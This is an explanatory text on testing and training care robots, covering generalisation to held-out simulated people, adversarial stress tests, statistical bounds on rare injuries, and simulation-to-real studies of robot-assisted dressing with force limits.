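A compliant arm can push less hard against someone who coughs, but its control policy may still do badly if nobody coughed during training. Researchers measure this by testing robots on *held-out people*, simulated or real people whose bodies or behaviour the robot did not encounter in training. Many of the success rates reported for care robots come from tests with the same partner the robot trained with, so they are weak evidence of how well it will work with a new patient.

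### Why a familiar partner misleads

A robot that always trains with the same simulated person can come to rely on that person's habits, such as turning an arm outwards after two seconds. Training looks for the best policy for that first partner,

$$\pi_R^* = \arg\max_{\pi_R} J(\pi_R, \pi_{\text{first}})$$

and the next person doesn't appear in this expression, so the result with them could be anything.

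Hinckeldey and colleagues used Assistax to look for habits shared only by robots and simulated people trained together. For each task, they took 32 robots and 32 simulated people from separately trained pairs and tested every robot with every person. Some strategies were incompatible, and in one case only the original partners worked well together.

Practice with one partner works poorly for these robots, even though computer programs have become excellent at chess and Go by playing against copies of themselves. In a contest, an opponent who plays worse than expected makes winning easier. But He, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* that in cooperative tasks, a robot that assumes its partner will act optimally can fail dramatically when the partner doesn't.

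### Varying bodies at random

The simplest remedy is to change the simulated body before every episode, which is called domain randomization. For example, the revised policies in the virtual reality study trained with random torso heights and waist angles.

*GenPHRI* describes a larger version of this idea. Its policies learned by imitating 1,000 simulated demonstrations spread over 100 bodies, rather than by trial and error. The researchers tested them on 20 simulated bodies that were not used in training, then on real people without any further training. In one task the robot wiped a person's back and the backs of their legs, and in the other it scratched along a forearm, sometimes while the person moved the arm. The simulated test counted a target as complete when the tool passed within 2 centimetres of it, so a towel could pass without touching the skin. The physical test required contact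 or the removal of a mark.

Varying the bodies of simulated people doesn't help much if they all behave alike. According to *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* (2026), many existing methods rely on simulated people who barely move. The paper's simulated person learns by reinforcement learning to react to the robot's help, and earns reward for moving like people in motion recordings. The robot receives its own joint positions and a *point cloud*, a set of 3D points from a depth camera that describes the visible surfaces of the person's body, but never the person's exact joint angles. This removes some of the privileged information that makes simulated tests too easy, although the robot still has only one simulated partner, even if a realistic one.

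### Training with a population of partners

A robot can also practise with many simulated people who behave differently. At the start of each episode the simulator picks a partner at random from a training set $\Pi_{\text{train}}$, and the robot looks for the policy with the best average result:

$$\max_{\pi_R}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_H \sim \Pi_{\text{train}}}\left[J(\pi_R, \pi_H)\right]$$

When a robot trains with several partners, a habit that suits only one of them lowers the reward with all the others, so training discourages it. But the average reward across partners can hide one whom the robot treats badly, just as an average cost can hide a rare hard blow.

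Hinckeldey and colleagues built a population of 630 simulated people for each Assistax task. They trained each person together with a robot, then discarded the robot. The people differ in their preferences for force, speed and number of contacts, in their disabilities, and in the habits they picked up during training. In the main experiment, a new robot trained with 5 of these people and was then tested with the other 625.

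The robot's reward was clearly lower with the new people in this test. The researchers separated the two parts of the reward and found that almost all of the gap came from poor adaptation to unfamiliar preferences. The robot could still find the mouth or the arm, but it moved or pressed in ways the new person didn't like.

The size of this effect depends on how narrow a preference can be. In Assistax, a person gives full marks for any speed inside a preferred range, and the marks fall along a bell curve outside it. A robot that learned to move at 13 centimetres per second would get full marks from someone who prefers 6 to 14, but almost none from someone who prefers 3 to 6, a range the simulator also allows.

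The simulator gave the robot each person's ranges and weights as seven extra numbers, so the robot didn't have to guess these preferences. It plausibly failed because five examples are too few to learn what seven numbers mean. The network could have memorized the five settings or ignored the numbers.

Hinckeldey and colleagues also made the test hard on purpose by choosing the five training partners who cared most about speed. These partners gave less weight to force, so the robot had little incentive to learn about it. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers trained with more partners or picked them at random. This is encouraging for designers, since simulated partners are easy to generate. But the 625 test partners came from the same generator as the five, with the same simplified body and the same kinds of preference. Training on more of them prepares a robot only for the kinds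 of people the generator produces, which do not include someone who falls asleep during a meal.

### Inferring what the person needs

A population policy that treats everyone alike has to compromise. If half the partners want the spoon to move slowly and half want it to move fast, the policy may settle on a medium speed that suits neither group. Alternatively, the robot can work out during the task what kind of person it is helping. PALM (Prediction-based Assistive Latent eMbedding), developed by He, Raghunathan and colleagues, is a method for doing this.

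PALM has three networks. The first, the encoder, reads the last four time steps, including where the person's joints were, how the person moved and what the robot did. It condenses them into a description $z$ of just four numbers. The second is the robot's policy, which chooses an action from the current observation and $z$. The third, the decoder, tries to predict the person's next movement from $z$ alone. Training reduces the prediction error

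$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \left\lVert D(z) - a^{H}_{\text{next}} \right\rVert^2 + c\,\mathrm{KL}\left(E(z \mid \text{history})\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}\right)$$

where $D$ is the decoder, $E$ is the encoder and $a^{H}_{\text{next}}$ is the movement the person actually makes. The second term penalizes descriptions that stray far from a standard bell-shaped distribution $\mathcal{N}$, which encourages the encoder to place similar people close together. The weight $c$ sets how much this term counts.

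The reasoning is that predicting a person's next movement requires knowing something about what they want. If a woman keeps turning her forearm towards the robot, a description of her that predicts this probably includes the fact that her forearm itches. Older methods predicted the reward instead, but a low reward shows only that the robot is doing badly, and people with different needs can produce the same reward. Movement is also easier to measure, because a camera can track it, whereas a real patient doesn't give the robot a score ten times a second.

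Because the prediction needs no score, PALM can keep learning with a new person. The robot spends 25 episodes with them, about two and a half minutes by the researchers' count. PALM then adjusts the encoder and decoder in one to five small steps to predict that person better.

He and colleagues tested PALM mainly on itch scratching in Assistive Gym, with a Jaco arm that couldn't observe where the itch was. They divided the surface of the person's arms into four parts, trained with people who itched in three of them and tested with people who itched in the fourth. In the hardest version, the simulated people also differed in how much effort they made. If moving was easy for them, some tended to scratch the itch themselves instead of showing the robot where it was. A simpler test took place on a flat surface, where the robot had to push a person towards a hidden target and could infer the target's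 direction only from how the person pushed back.

The table gives average reward on a scale where 1 corresponds to a robot with full knowledge of the person. The comparison network also remembers recent steps but doesn't form a separate description of the person.

| Task | PALM, people like those in training | PALM, held-out people | PALM, held-out people after adaptation | Comparison network, held-out people |
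|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing towards a hidden target | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Itch along a line | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Itch anywhere on the arms | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Itch anywhere, varied effort | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

PALM performed better than the comparison network with held-out people in every task. Its reward still fell by about a third when the itch moved to a new part of a line, and in the most varied population it received about a quarter of the reward an informed robot would. Adaptation improved results by 0.01 to 0.05.

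The evidence that predicting movements was the main reason the method worked is weaker than the evidence for the main result. When the researchers removed the prediction error from training, the scores on the three scratching tests were 0.50, 0.45 and 0.25, compared with 0.48, 0.49 and 0.26 when they included it. The first score was slightly higher without the prediction error, but the difference was well within the variation between training runs. Training the encoder and the policy together mattered much more. When the researchers trained the encoder first and then froze it, the scores dropped to 0.21, 0.15 and 0.11.

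In a bathing test, the robot had to find and clean a hidden patch on the forearm. It trained with 18 simulated people and was tested with 6 new ones. PALM again did best, but by a smaller margin. He et al. suggest that the robot could succeed just by keeping its tool on the forearm while the person turned the dirty patch towards it.

Qin and colleagues' robot infers how much a person dislikes spills and force. Their full method raised the success rate in bathing from 15 to 60 percent. But the robot makes its estimates over a whole training run with the same simulated person, so designers can't tell from this result how quickly it would learn a new person's preferences.

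Inference creates its own safety problem because the robot has to act before it knows much about the person. Its first guesses may be wrong, and in the pushing task it could learn nothing until it touched someone. He and colleagues warn that PALM works best with people similar to the training population and has no safety policy to fall back on. Adaptation also changes the network, so it is no longer exactly the one that passed the tests. It would be sensible to add a run-time filter that limits force regardless of $z$, and designers could restrict adaptation to speed and timing, leaving the force limits fixed.

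### Searching for people who make the robot fail

Testing a robot on held-out people reveals only the failures those people happen to cause. Designers can instead train a simulated person to make the robot fail. But if that person can move without limits, it will thrash about in ways no patient would, and almost any robot will fail. In *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, He, Erickson and colleagues (2023) therefore used a method called RIGID to look for simulated people who move believably and still cause failures.

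RIGID freezes the robot's policy $\pi_R$ and trains a new simulated person $\pi_H'$ to maximize

$$-R(\pi_R, \pi_H') - \lambda\,D(\pi_H', \pi_H)$$

Here $R$ is the reward that the robot and person earn together, and $D$ measures how much the new person's movements differ from those of the original simulated person, $\pi_H$. When $\lambda$ is zero, the new person acts only to reduce $R$. As $\lambda$ becomes very large, the new person behaves like the original and the robot does well. Values between these extremes produce the interesting people.

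To measure how much the adversary's movements differ from the original person's, the researchers recorded 40 episodes with that person, ten minutes in total. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these recordings from the adversary's movements, while the adversary learns to produce movements that the discriminator misclassifies. An adversary's naturalness is the share of its behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the original person's.

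RIGID repeats this for many values of $\lambda$, choosing more of them where naturalness jumps. A graph then plots each resulting person by naturalness and by harm to the robot's reward. The outermost points form the *natural-adversarial frontier*, which shows the worst result found at each level of naturalness. A robust robot has a frontier that drops steeply, because only very strange behaviour defeats it. The area under the curve summarises robustness in one number, and lower is better. One curve took 54 training runs and 648 hours of processor-core time, which is a lot of computation but puts no one at risk.

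The first robots tested had learned itch scratching with ordinary PPO and succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time with their training partner. But RIGID found many people with naturalness between 0.4 and 0.8 who caused failures, and in some of these failures the arm hit the person's head.

He and colleagues then compared the search with real people in virtual reality. Eight newcomers used the robot normally, and one of the researchers deliberately tried to make it collide. None of the nine produced behaviour worse than the frontier at the same level of naturalness. The researcher found that just extending an arm could send one robot into an unstable spin. RIGID had already rated that robot as the less robust of the two. The results support using the search before a user trial, though a test with nine people can't show that it finds every failure.

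The researchers also compared methods meant to make robots more robust. One, adapted from Czempin and Gleave (2022), trains the robot with three partners instead of one.

| Training method | Area under the frontier (lower is better) | Success with ordinary simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO, one partner | 0.630 | 100% |
| Three partners | 0.584 | 83% |
| PALM | 0.668 | 95% |
| Ordinary PPO, then more training with failures found by RIGID | 0.473 | 100% |

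He and colleagues write that the existing methods improved robustness, but PALM's area is larger than ordinary PPO's. Training with three partners reduced the area slightly, but the robot then failed with about one ordinary person in six. The differences between the first three rows may be partly due to chance, since robots that differed only in their random starting values also had noticeably different curves.

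The last row shows the most useful result for designers. The researchers picked the adversaries that did the most damage while still moving fairly naturally, and mixed them into 15 percent of further training. The area fell by a quarter, and the robot succeeded as often as before. But the same kind of search produced both the training examples and the test, so the robot may have learned to resist these adversaries in particular.

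RIGID also defines natural movement narrowly, based on one healthy-looking simulated person. It would count a sudden spasm as unnatural, although some patients have spasms every day. For these patients, designers would have to record movements that include spasms or also examine the "unnatural" end of the curve. The discriminator has no memory, so the search finds strange positions more readily than strange timing, such as a head that turns half a second late.

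An adversarial search can prove that a failure is possible, but it can't estimate how often the failure would happen in daily care, because that depends on how often real people behave like the adversary.

### How many safe trials are enough

To estimate how often a robot hurts people, someone has to count trials, and the numbers needed for rare injuries are discouraging. Let $p$ be the probability of an injury per bite. If bites are independent, the chance of $n$ bites without an injury is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

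$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the same formula, with bounds of 13.9 percent after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8 percent after 50.

After 100 clean trials the bound is 2.95 percent. Assume that a person takes 120 bites a day, or 40 at each of three meals. At the bound, the expected number of injuries is

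$$120 \times 0.0295 \approx 3.5\ \text{per day}$$

and the chance of getting through the day unhurt is under 3 percent. The robot may be far safer than this, but 100 clean trials can't rule it out.

To bound the risk at 1 in 10,000 bites, the robot needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.0001)} \approx 29{,}956$$

clean trials, or about 250 days of one person's meals. The next table extends the calculation.

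| Trials without an injury | Upper bound per bite | Injuries at that rate, with 120 bites a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 17 a day |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.5 a day |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | One every 3 days |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | One every 83 days |
| About 131,000 | 0.0023% | One a year |

Even a risk of 1 in 10,000 would allow more than four injuries a year, which is unacceptable if the injury is a broken tooth. In the last row, testers need about three periods without an injury to show with 95 percent confidence that a robot injures someone less than once per period on average. To show that it causes less than one injury in ten years of use, they would need about 30 years of meals without an injury, though they could spread these over many people.

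If one injury occurs during testing, the bound rises from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so testers need roughly 47,400 trials to reach 1 in 10,000. They can lower this number by accepting less confidence. *CORE-RL* (2026), which describes a way to evaluate finished policies, uses 90 percent confidence and needs only about 45 episodes without a failure to bound the failure rate at 5 percent. At the same confidence, a bound of 1 in 10,000 would still take about 23,000 such episodes.

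All of these figures hold only if the trials are independent. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials are often correlated because they share a set-up, an operator or a continuous session. Suppose testers give ten people ten spoonfuls each and nobody gets hurt. If the danger depends mostly on the person, for example on whether they have a bite reflex, the ten spoonfuls to one person are nearly the same trial repeated. The sample is then effectively 10 people, and the robot could still be dangerous for up to 26 percent of people. To bring that figure below 3 percent, testers would need about 100 people, however many spoonfuls each one eats.

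Software changes can add to the testing required. If engineers retrain the policy after 20,000 bites without an incident, they can't count those bites as evidence that the new policy is safe unless they can argue that the change doesn't affect safety.

A simulator can easily supply the trials. At 200 steps per episode, 30,000 spoonfuls take about six million steps, which Assistax could run in under three minutes. But the resulting bound applies only to simulated people. If the simulated lips are too soft, every trial shares that error. Testers can also learn more from each real trial by recording the peak force as well as whether an injury occurred. If the force approaches the limit in one trial out of fifty, testers have a warning long before anyone is hurt. Estimating injuries from these near misses still requires assuming that rare hard contacts follow the same pattern as common light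 ones, which may not hold when, for example, the spoon catches a tooth.

### From the simulator to the patient

No single test can provide both large numbers and real patients, so a sensible programme has several stages. Each should expose faults before the next puts anyone at greater risk.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Faulty rewards, weak points with varied bodies, failures in tens of thousands of trials | Errors in the simulator's own bodies, contact and sensors |
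| Virtual reality | How real people move when a robot arm approaches | How they react to being touched or hurt |
| Physical dummy | Real forces, motor delays and sensor errors, and movement past a joint's limit | Pain, fear, intention and injury to skin |
| Volunteers | Discomfort, reflexes and failures of the complete system | The effects of frailty, spasms or an inability to report pain |
| Intended users | Whether the robot suits the people who need it | Rare injuries, if only a few people take part |

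Virtual reality was useful in the Assistive Gym study, where pilot sessions showed that some robots moved away from the person. But participants feel no contact, so a volunteer may hold still while a virtual spoon passes through their cheek.

Testing on a dummy is the first stage at which the robot can push on a real object. *Physical Twins* describes a motorized shoulder and arm for this purpose. Most humanoid robots have shoulders with fixed axes of rotation, but a person's shoulder blade also slides and tilts. The dummy reproduces both kinds of motion with five degrees of freedom. Its range of motion matches or exceeds that of an able-bodied adult, so engineers can program a smaller range to imitate a particular patient.

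The software describes the permitted range as a cone around the shoulder. Inside the cone the arm moves freely. Outside it, the motors push back with a torque

$$\tau = k\,\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle by which the arm has passed the limit and $k$ is the stiffness. Changing the cone turns the dummy into a different patient within moments, and the motors record exactly how far the robot pushed the joint, which nobody can measure as directly in a living shoulder.

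The developers checked nine combinations of cone and stiffness with a force sensor, and the torque was off by 0.019 to 0.086 newton-metres. These errors are small, but at the stiffest setting, 1.5 newton-metres per radian, an arm 10 degrees past its limit pushes back with only 0.26 newton-metres. The developers calculate that the test robot needs about 0.7 newton-metres to sense resistance clearly. At this setting, the arm would have to go 27 degrees past its limit to produce that much. A stiffer setting would reduce that angle.

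In demonstrations, a robot arm lifted the dummy's upper arm into position for dressing and raised the shoulder from under the armpit. The developers haven't yet trained a policy on the dummy or compared its resistance with that of a living shoulder. They report that some parts bend under high force, and that the device is too heavy and bulky to look like a shoulder, which interferes with software that estimates pose from camera images. The dummy is therefore better suited to testing force than to testing the whole system.

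Tests on a stand-in for a person can be repeated far more often than tests on people. If each lift took 20 seconds, the robot could complete 30,000 lifts in about a week of continuous running. Testers could also deliberately introduce bad conditions, such as a failed camera or a joint limit that changes halfway through, without needing anyone's consent.

Volunteers come next because they can move unexpectedly and say what hurts. Healthy adults are a sensible choice for first contact because they can pull away or press a stop button, but they also make a robot look better than it is. In the handover trials with ContactRL, some participants shifted their hands to compensate for an inaccurate gripper. Researchers could reduce this help by asking volunteers to stay limp or look away in some trials. Asking them to imitate a tremor is less useful, because people tend to act out a condition as they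 imagine it.

The intended users have to take part eventually, since no earlier stage includes their skin, reflexes or ways of communicating. Researchers have tested dressing and feeding robots with people, but these trials are far too small to put a bound on the rate of rare harm. If 25 people each ate with a robot for ten days, they would take 30,000 bites, just enough for the 1 in 10,000 bound if nobody was hurt and the bites were independent. Until a robot has such a record, its use requires a caregiver within reach, force limits that don't depend on the policy, and a log of every bite as well as every injury, so that researchers can calculate the injury rate.

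## Dressing a person, from simulation to real arms

Researchers have already tested dressing policies, trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, on real people in studies of several hundred trials each. *One Policy to Dress Them All* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) cites US health statistics according to which 92 percent of nursing-home residents and home-care patients need help with dressing. Most of the work covers only the part of the task in which a robot arm, already holding a garment near its shoulder opening, pulls the sleeve over the person's hand and elbow and up to the shoulder.

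### What makes a sleeve difficult

A spoon in the air has six degrees of freedom, but a sleeve can bend, fold or stretch at any point. Simulators usually represent cloth as a mesh of small triangles whose corners all move separately. In *Learning Human Behaviors for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, Clegg, Yu and colleagues (2017) write that a full description of the cloth takes well beyond hundreds of thousands of numbers. A camera can measure only the part of the cloth facing it.

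The garment also hides the arm. The robot has to change direction at the elbow, but the sleeve may cover the joint by the time the robot reaches it. Turning too early bunches the cloth in front of the elbow, and turning too late pulls the sleeve tight around it.

A snag raises the force quickly. Suppose a sleeve catches on a thumb while the gripper keeps moving at 5 centimetres per second. If the trapped cloth acts like a spring with a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, the pull reaches 15 newtons after 0.6 seconds. With a firmer fabric of 2,000 newtons per metre, it reaches the same force in 0.15 seconds, after the gripper has moved only 7.5 millimetres, a distance a camera would hardly detect.

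### A simulated person who reaches into a sleeve

Clegg and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to train a simulated person, rather than the robot, to put an arm into the sleeve of a hospital gown. A gripper held the sleeve still or moved it in a straight line from the front or the side. They wanted to find out whether there was any way a cooperative person could move to complete the task with a given robot, so the policy models what people can do rather than what they usually do.

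The policy received 163 numbers as input. The body's joint angles and speeds took up 66 of them, and the contact forces at 22 points on the body took up another 66. Another 22 showed whether each point touched the inside or the outside of the gown. The last nine gave the location of the sleeve opening and a suggested direction for the hand. The policy's output controlled 11 joints in the torso and right arm.

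The main reward was the length of arm inside the sleeve. Before the hand was in, the reward was the negative of the distance from the hand to the opening. A penalty applied when any triangle of cloth stretched to more than about 15 times its normal area, and rose with further stretching until about 20 times. A real gown would tear long before that, so the threshold is only a rough sign of hard pulling in this simulator. Clegg and colleagues also considered ending the episode when the cloth stretched too far, but found that this made the policies overly cautious.

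In 100 trials, the full policy usually got the arm most of the way in without much stretching. A version without the contact-force input and the stretch penalty also got the arm in, but its maximum stretch averaged more than 20. Because the researchers removed both at once, the test doesn't show how much each contributed. Without the suggested direction, the hand hovered near the opening. The simulator calculates that direction from the exact shape of the gown, information that no real robot has.

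The work was done only in simulation, but its measure of progress remained in use. Clegg and colleagues later trained the robot and the person together, and this method produced the large rise in dressing success in Assistive Gym.

### One policy for many arm positions

Wang and colleagues trained a dressing policy in simulation and then used it on real arms. The policy receives a point cloud from a single depth camera, with each point labelled as arm, garment or gripper. The robot records the arm before the sleeve covers it and keeps using that recording, so the person has to hold still. Each action is a small shift and rotation of the gripper, written as six numbers. The number for roll is always zero because dressing doesn't require the gripper to roll.

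The network outputs an action for every point in the cloud, and the robot carries out only the action for the gripper's point. This did slightly better than compressing the whole cloud into one action.

The main reward follows the sleeve along the arm:

$$r_m = \begin{cases} -\,\text{distance from opening to fingertip} & \text{before the forearm} \\ L_{\text{forearm}} & \text{on the forearm} \\ L_{\text{forearm}} + 5\,L_{\text{upper}} & \text{past the elbow} \end{cases}$$

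where each $L$ is the length of that part of the arm inside the sleeve. The factor of 5 encourages the robot to make the turn at the elbow. Smaller terms keep the garment centred on the arm, subtract 0.01 when the gripper comes within a centimetre of the skin, and subtract 0.001 for each unit of force above 1,000.

These safety terms are weak. Pulling the sleeve two more millimetres along the upper arm adds 0.01 to the reward at each step, which cancels the penalty for nearly touching the skin. The simulator's force units don't correspond to newtons. The researchers set the threshold at 1,000 because the simulated cloth starts to pass through the arm at about that force, and the threshold has no known relation to pain.

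A single policy trained on all arm positions covered only 34 percent of the upper arm in simulation. The right movement for a straight arm can be wrong for a bent one, so what the policy learns from different positions can conflict. The researchers therefore divided each of three joint angles, one at the shoulder and two at the elbow, into three intervals. That gave 27 ranges of arm position, and they trained a separate "teacher" policy for each with soft actor-critic, the same algorithm ContactRL used. The training set combined these ranges with five garments and many body shapes.

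They then combined the teachers into one "student" policy, a method known as *policy distillation*. The student continues to learn from reward, but also pays for differing from the teacher:

$$L = L_{\text{SAC}} + \beta\left[(\mu_s - \mu_t)^2 + \left(\sqrt{\sigma_s} - \sqrt{\sigma_t}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is each policy's average action in a situation, $\sigma$ is the variance around it, and the subscripts stand for student and teacher. The weight $\beta$ was 0.01. The distilled policy covered 68 percent of the upper arm, twice as much as the policy trained without teachers. Replacing this measure with the more common Kullback-Leibler divergence lowered coverage to 45 percent.

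Distillation also helped with the simulation-to-reality gap. The teachers received clean point clouds, while the student received damaged ones, in which patches of cloth were missing, shrunken or enlarged and the gripper's position was wrong. Learning the teachers' actions from damaged point clouds was easier for the student than discovering good actions from those point clouds alone.

#### Seventeen volunteers

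On a mannequin, the distilled policy succeeded in all 50 trials, while the undistilled policy succeeded in none. Wang and colleagues then tested the robot on 17 volunteers, 11 men and 6 women aged 19 to 29. The garments were a vest, a hospital gown and three cardigans, and each volunteer held five arm positions. Of the 510 trials, 425 used the distilled policy.

On average, the sleeve covered 86 percent of the arm and 71 percent of the upper arm. But the robot succeeded in only 57 percent of trials, where success meant covering a marker four fifths of the way up the upper arm. Average arm coverage is so much higher than the success rate because the hand and forearm make up about half of the measured length, so a sleeve stuck at the elbow still scores about 50 percent. On the 85 trials that allow a direct comparison, the undistilled policy covered 63 percent of the arm and succeeded in 1 percent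 of trials.

The long-sleeved cardigans were the hardest garments to put on, and the vest was the easiest, even though the training set contained nothing sleeveless. Arms with sharp bends at the shoulder and elbow gave the worst results. In some failures, the gripper moved up and down without advancing. In others, the cloth caught on the arm because the gripper pulled too high or turned too early at the elbow, or because the arm had moved. The simulated garments were stretchier and more slippery than real ones, so the same mistakes often had no consequences in training.

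The policy received no force readings on the real robot, so it had no direct signal that a sleeve had snagged. Wang and colleagues suggested adding a force sensor.

Most volunteers had sore arms after holding still for 30 trials. In a small extra test, one volunteer bent an elbow inwards after the camera had recorded the arm. The robot succeeded when the bend was 5 degrees but failed at 10 degrees.

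### A force model learned from real arms

In *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023) kept the visual policy from simulation and trained a separate network on real people to predict force. They chose this over retraining the policy in simulation with force as an added input because simulators get the forces between cloth and skin wrong.

This network receives the point cloud, the last five force readings $F$ and a proposed action $a$, and predicts the force at the next step, $d(o, F, a)$. At each step the robot then looks for

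$$\max_a\ \pi(a \mid o) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(o, F, a) \le \tau$$

where $\pi$ is the visual policy, $o$ is the point cloud and $\tau$ is the force limit. In practice, the robot samples a set of possible actions, discards those with a predicted force above the limit, and carries out the remaining one that the visual policy rates as most probable. This takes 0.065 seconds. If every sampled action exceeds the limit, the robot takes the one with the lowest predicted force, and this happened in about 4 percent of time steps.

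Sun and colleagues set the force limit at 5.4 newtons, based on the forces in earlier successful trials. They judged that this would be comfortable, but did not measure pain or injury to set it. The trial stopped if the force exceeded 15 newtons.

To train the force model, the researchers ran 264 trials on 11 people aged 22 to 50. In a third of the trials, the robot sometimes moved at random, which gave the model examples of bad actions but meant trying them on volunteers.

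#### A comparison with constrained training

Sun and colleagues also compared their method with the constrained training described earlier. They couldn't do this safely on people, so they used two simulators with different physics. They first trained the policies in one simulator and used the other in place of the real world.

| Method | Arm dressed | Average excess force, in simulator units | Attempts needed in the second simulator |
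|---|---|---|---|
| Visual policy with force model | 74% | 2.65 | 225 |
| Visual policy alone | 77% | 45.45 | 0 |
| Policy with vision and force, force penalized in the reward | 58% | 7.51 | 7,987 |
| Policy with vision and force, penalty adjusted by a multiplier | 52% | 4.83 | 8,278 |

The multiplier reduced force more than a fixed penalty did, as intended, but both methods dressed much less of the arm than the force model did and needed about 36 times as many attempts. At 50 seconds each, 8,278 attempts on real people would take about 115 hours, and many would involve unsafe forces. Learning to predict force needs less data because every time step supplies a correct answer, while a policy has to find good actions by trial and error.

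#### Ten new volunteers

The final test involved 10 people aged 19 to 36 who had not helped train the model. Each tried two garments, a short-sleeved hospital gown and a long-sleeved cardigan, in two arm positions. There were 240 trials, 80 for each of three methods.

With the force model, the sleeve covered 81 percent of the arm, compared with 71 percent for both the visual policy alone and the policy that sometimes moved at random. Force above the limit averaged 0.089 newtons with the force model and 0.34 to 0.39 newtons with the other two policies. Participants typically agreed that the robot had dressed them, that its force was appropriate and that they were comfortable.

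Limiting the force slightly reduced how much of the arm the robot dressed in simulation but increased it on real arms, probably because real cloth snags. A rising pull usually means the sleeve has caught, so an action that lowers the force also tends to free the sleeve. Safety and performance conflict less in dressing than in tasks where pushing harder gets the work done faster.

The excess force is averaged over time, so an average excess of 0.089 newtons in a 50-step trial could come from a single step at almost 10 newtons. The sensor at the robot's wrist also can't show whether a seam is digging into the elbow.

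The model's predictions were off by an average of 0.048 newtons for the new people, compared with 0.006 for those in its training data. Both errors are small beside the 5.4-newton limit, but a low average could still include large errors during rare snags. Everyone wore a short-sleeved T-shirt, so dressing someone in a jacket over a jumper would be a new problem. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were younger than most people who need help. They expect the model to work for older people if it trains on data from them, but had not yet tested this.

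### Arms that move without cooperating

People scratch their heads, reach for a phone or let a tired arm drop while being dressed, so *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removes the requirement to hold still. The robot can no longer rely on an earlier recording of the arm, so its point cloud contains only the parts of the arm that the camera can currently see, along with the garment and the gripper. The policy also takes force as a direct input, given as three numbers, one for the pull along each axis. It still outputs a shift and rotation of the gripper.

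The simulator couldn't reliably model cloth on a moving arm, so the first stage of training again used arms that stayed still. The researchers then used this imperfect policy to dress 8 people aged 21 to 29, who made eight kinds of movement while being dressed in three garments. The second stage trained on the 192 recorded trials.

In that stage, the policy learned from the recordings by *offline reinforcement learning*, which improves a policy from stored experience without trying new actions on anyone. The force readings adjust the visual network through a scale and an offset at several layers:

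$$F' = \Gamma(f) \odot F + B(f)$$

Here $F$ is a set of visual features, $f$ is the measured force, and $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication. The same image can therefore lead to a different action when the sleeve is pulling hard.

#### A reward without a simulator

A simulator can calculate exactly how far the sleeve has moved, but this can't be done from a recording of a real trial. Hao and colleagues had a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, pick which of two images showed the dressing further along. They collected 4,000 of these comparisons and added 4,000 that favoured the later image of a trial. Favouring the later image is wrong when a trial goes badly, and the vision-language model is unreliable when two images look alike. In a test with three people, combining both kinds of comparison led to 73 percent coverage of the upper arm, compared with 66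 percent for the model's comparisons alone and 61 percent for the time-based ones alone.

The reward also includes a force penalty,

$$-0.1\,\min\left(1, \frac{\lVert f \rVert}{8}\right)^2$$

with $f$ in newtons. A pull of 4 newtons costs 0.025 and a pull of 8 costs 0.1, but a pull of 18 also costs 0.1. The researchers chose 8 newtons because 95 percent of the forces in their recordings were lower. Protection from large forces therefore comes from compliant control and from a rule that stops the trial at 18 newtons.

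#### Twelve volunteers and seven movements

The test involved 12 people aged 21 to 39 and two garments bought for the purpose, both with long, narrow sleeves that didn't stretch. Participants lowered their arm, rubbed their nose, waved, used a phone, took a bottle, scratched their head or improvised. Of the 264 trials, 168 used the new policy.

The sleeve covered 85 percent of the arm and 74 percent of the upper arm on average. Results by movement varied:

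| Movement | Whole arm dressed | Upper arm dressed |
|---|---|---|
| Waving | 93% | 87% |
| Using a phone | 92% | 86% |
| Taking a bottle | 92% | 84% |
| Scratching the head | 86% | 73% |
| Improvising | 86% | 74% |
| Rubbing the nose | 84% | 74% |
| Lowering the arm | 60% | 40% |

Lowering the arm hides most of it from the camera, and some participants pulled down hard on both the sleeve and the gripper. In one failure, the garment caught beneath the elbow. This is worrying because an arm sinking from fatigue is one of the most likely movements in real care. In another failure, the policy turned the gripper inwards while the sleeve was still on the forearm, and the gripper was in front of the person's body by the time the arm returned.

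Participants rated the new policy higher than both the visual policy and the force-constrained one on success, force, comfort and robustness to their movements, although its lead over the visual policy on robustness could be due to chance. The evaluation relied on coverage and ratings, so it did not compare measured forces.

Hao and colleagues also compared the methods in a simulator with moving arms. The new policy covered 64 percent of the upper arm, compared with 36 percent for the visual policy and 37 percent for the force-constrained policy. The force filter probably added so little because it doesn't predict where the person will move next. An action that would be gentle on a still arm can pull hard if the elbow drops a moment later.

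The robot is also slow, taking about a second per step, mostly because of the software that finds the garment in the image. A trial can last 80 seconds. With the firm fabric in the earlier example, the force from a snag could rise to several times 15 newtons between two decisions. The researchers also smooth the force readings to remove noise, which delays the policy's response to a sudden pull.

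### Learning from demonstrations instead

In *Dressing in Motion*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that built the force model, trained their real robot without simulated cloth or reinforcement learning. The robot learned from 210 demonstrations in which an operator steered it with a hand controller. They used a *diffusion policy*, which starts with random numbers and refines them step by step into a short sequence of movements like those in the demonstrations. The policy's inputs are a point cloud of the person's arm and the garment, and the gripper's pose.

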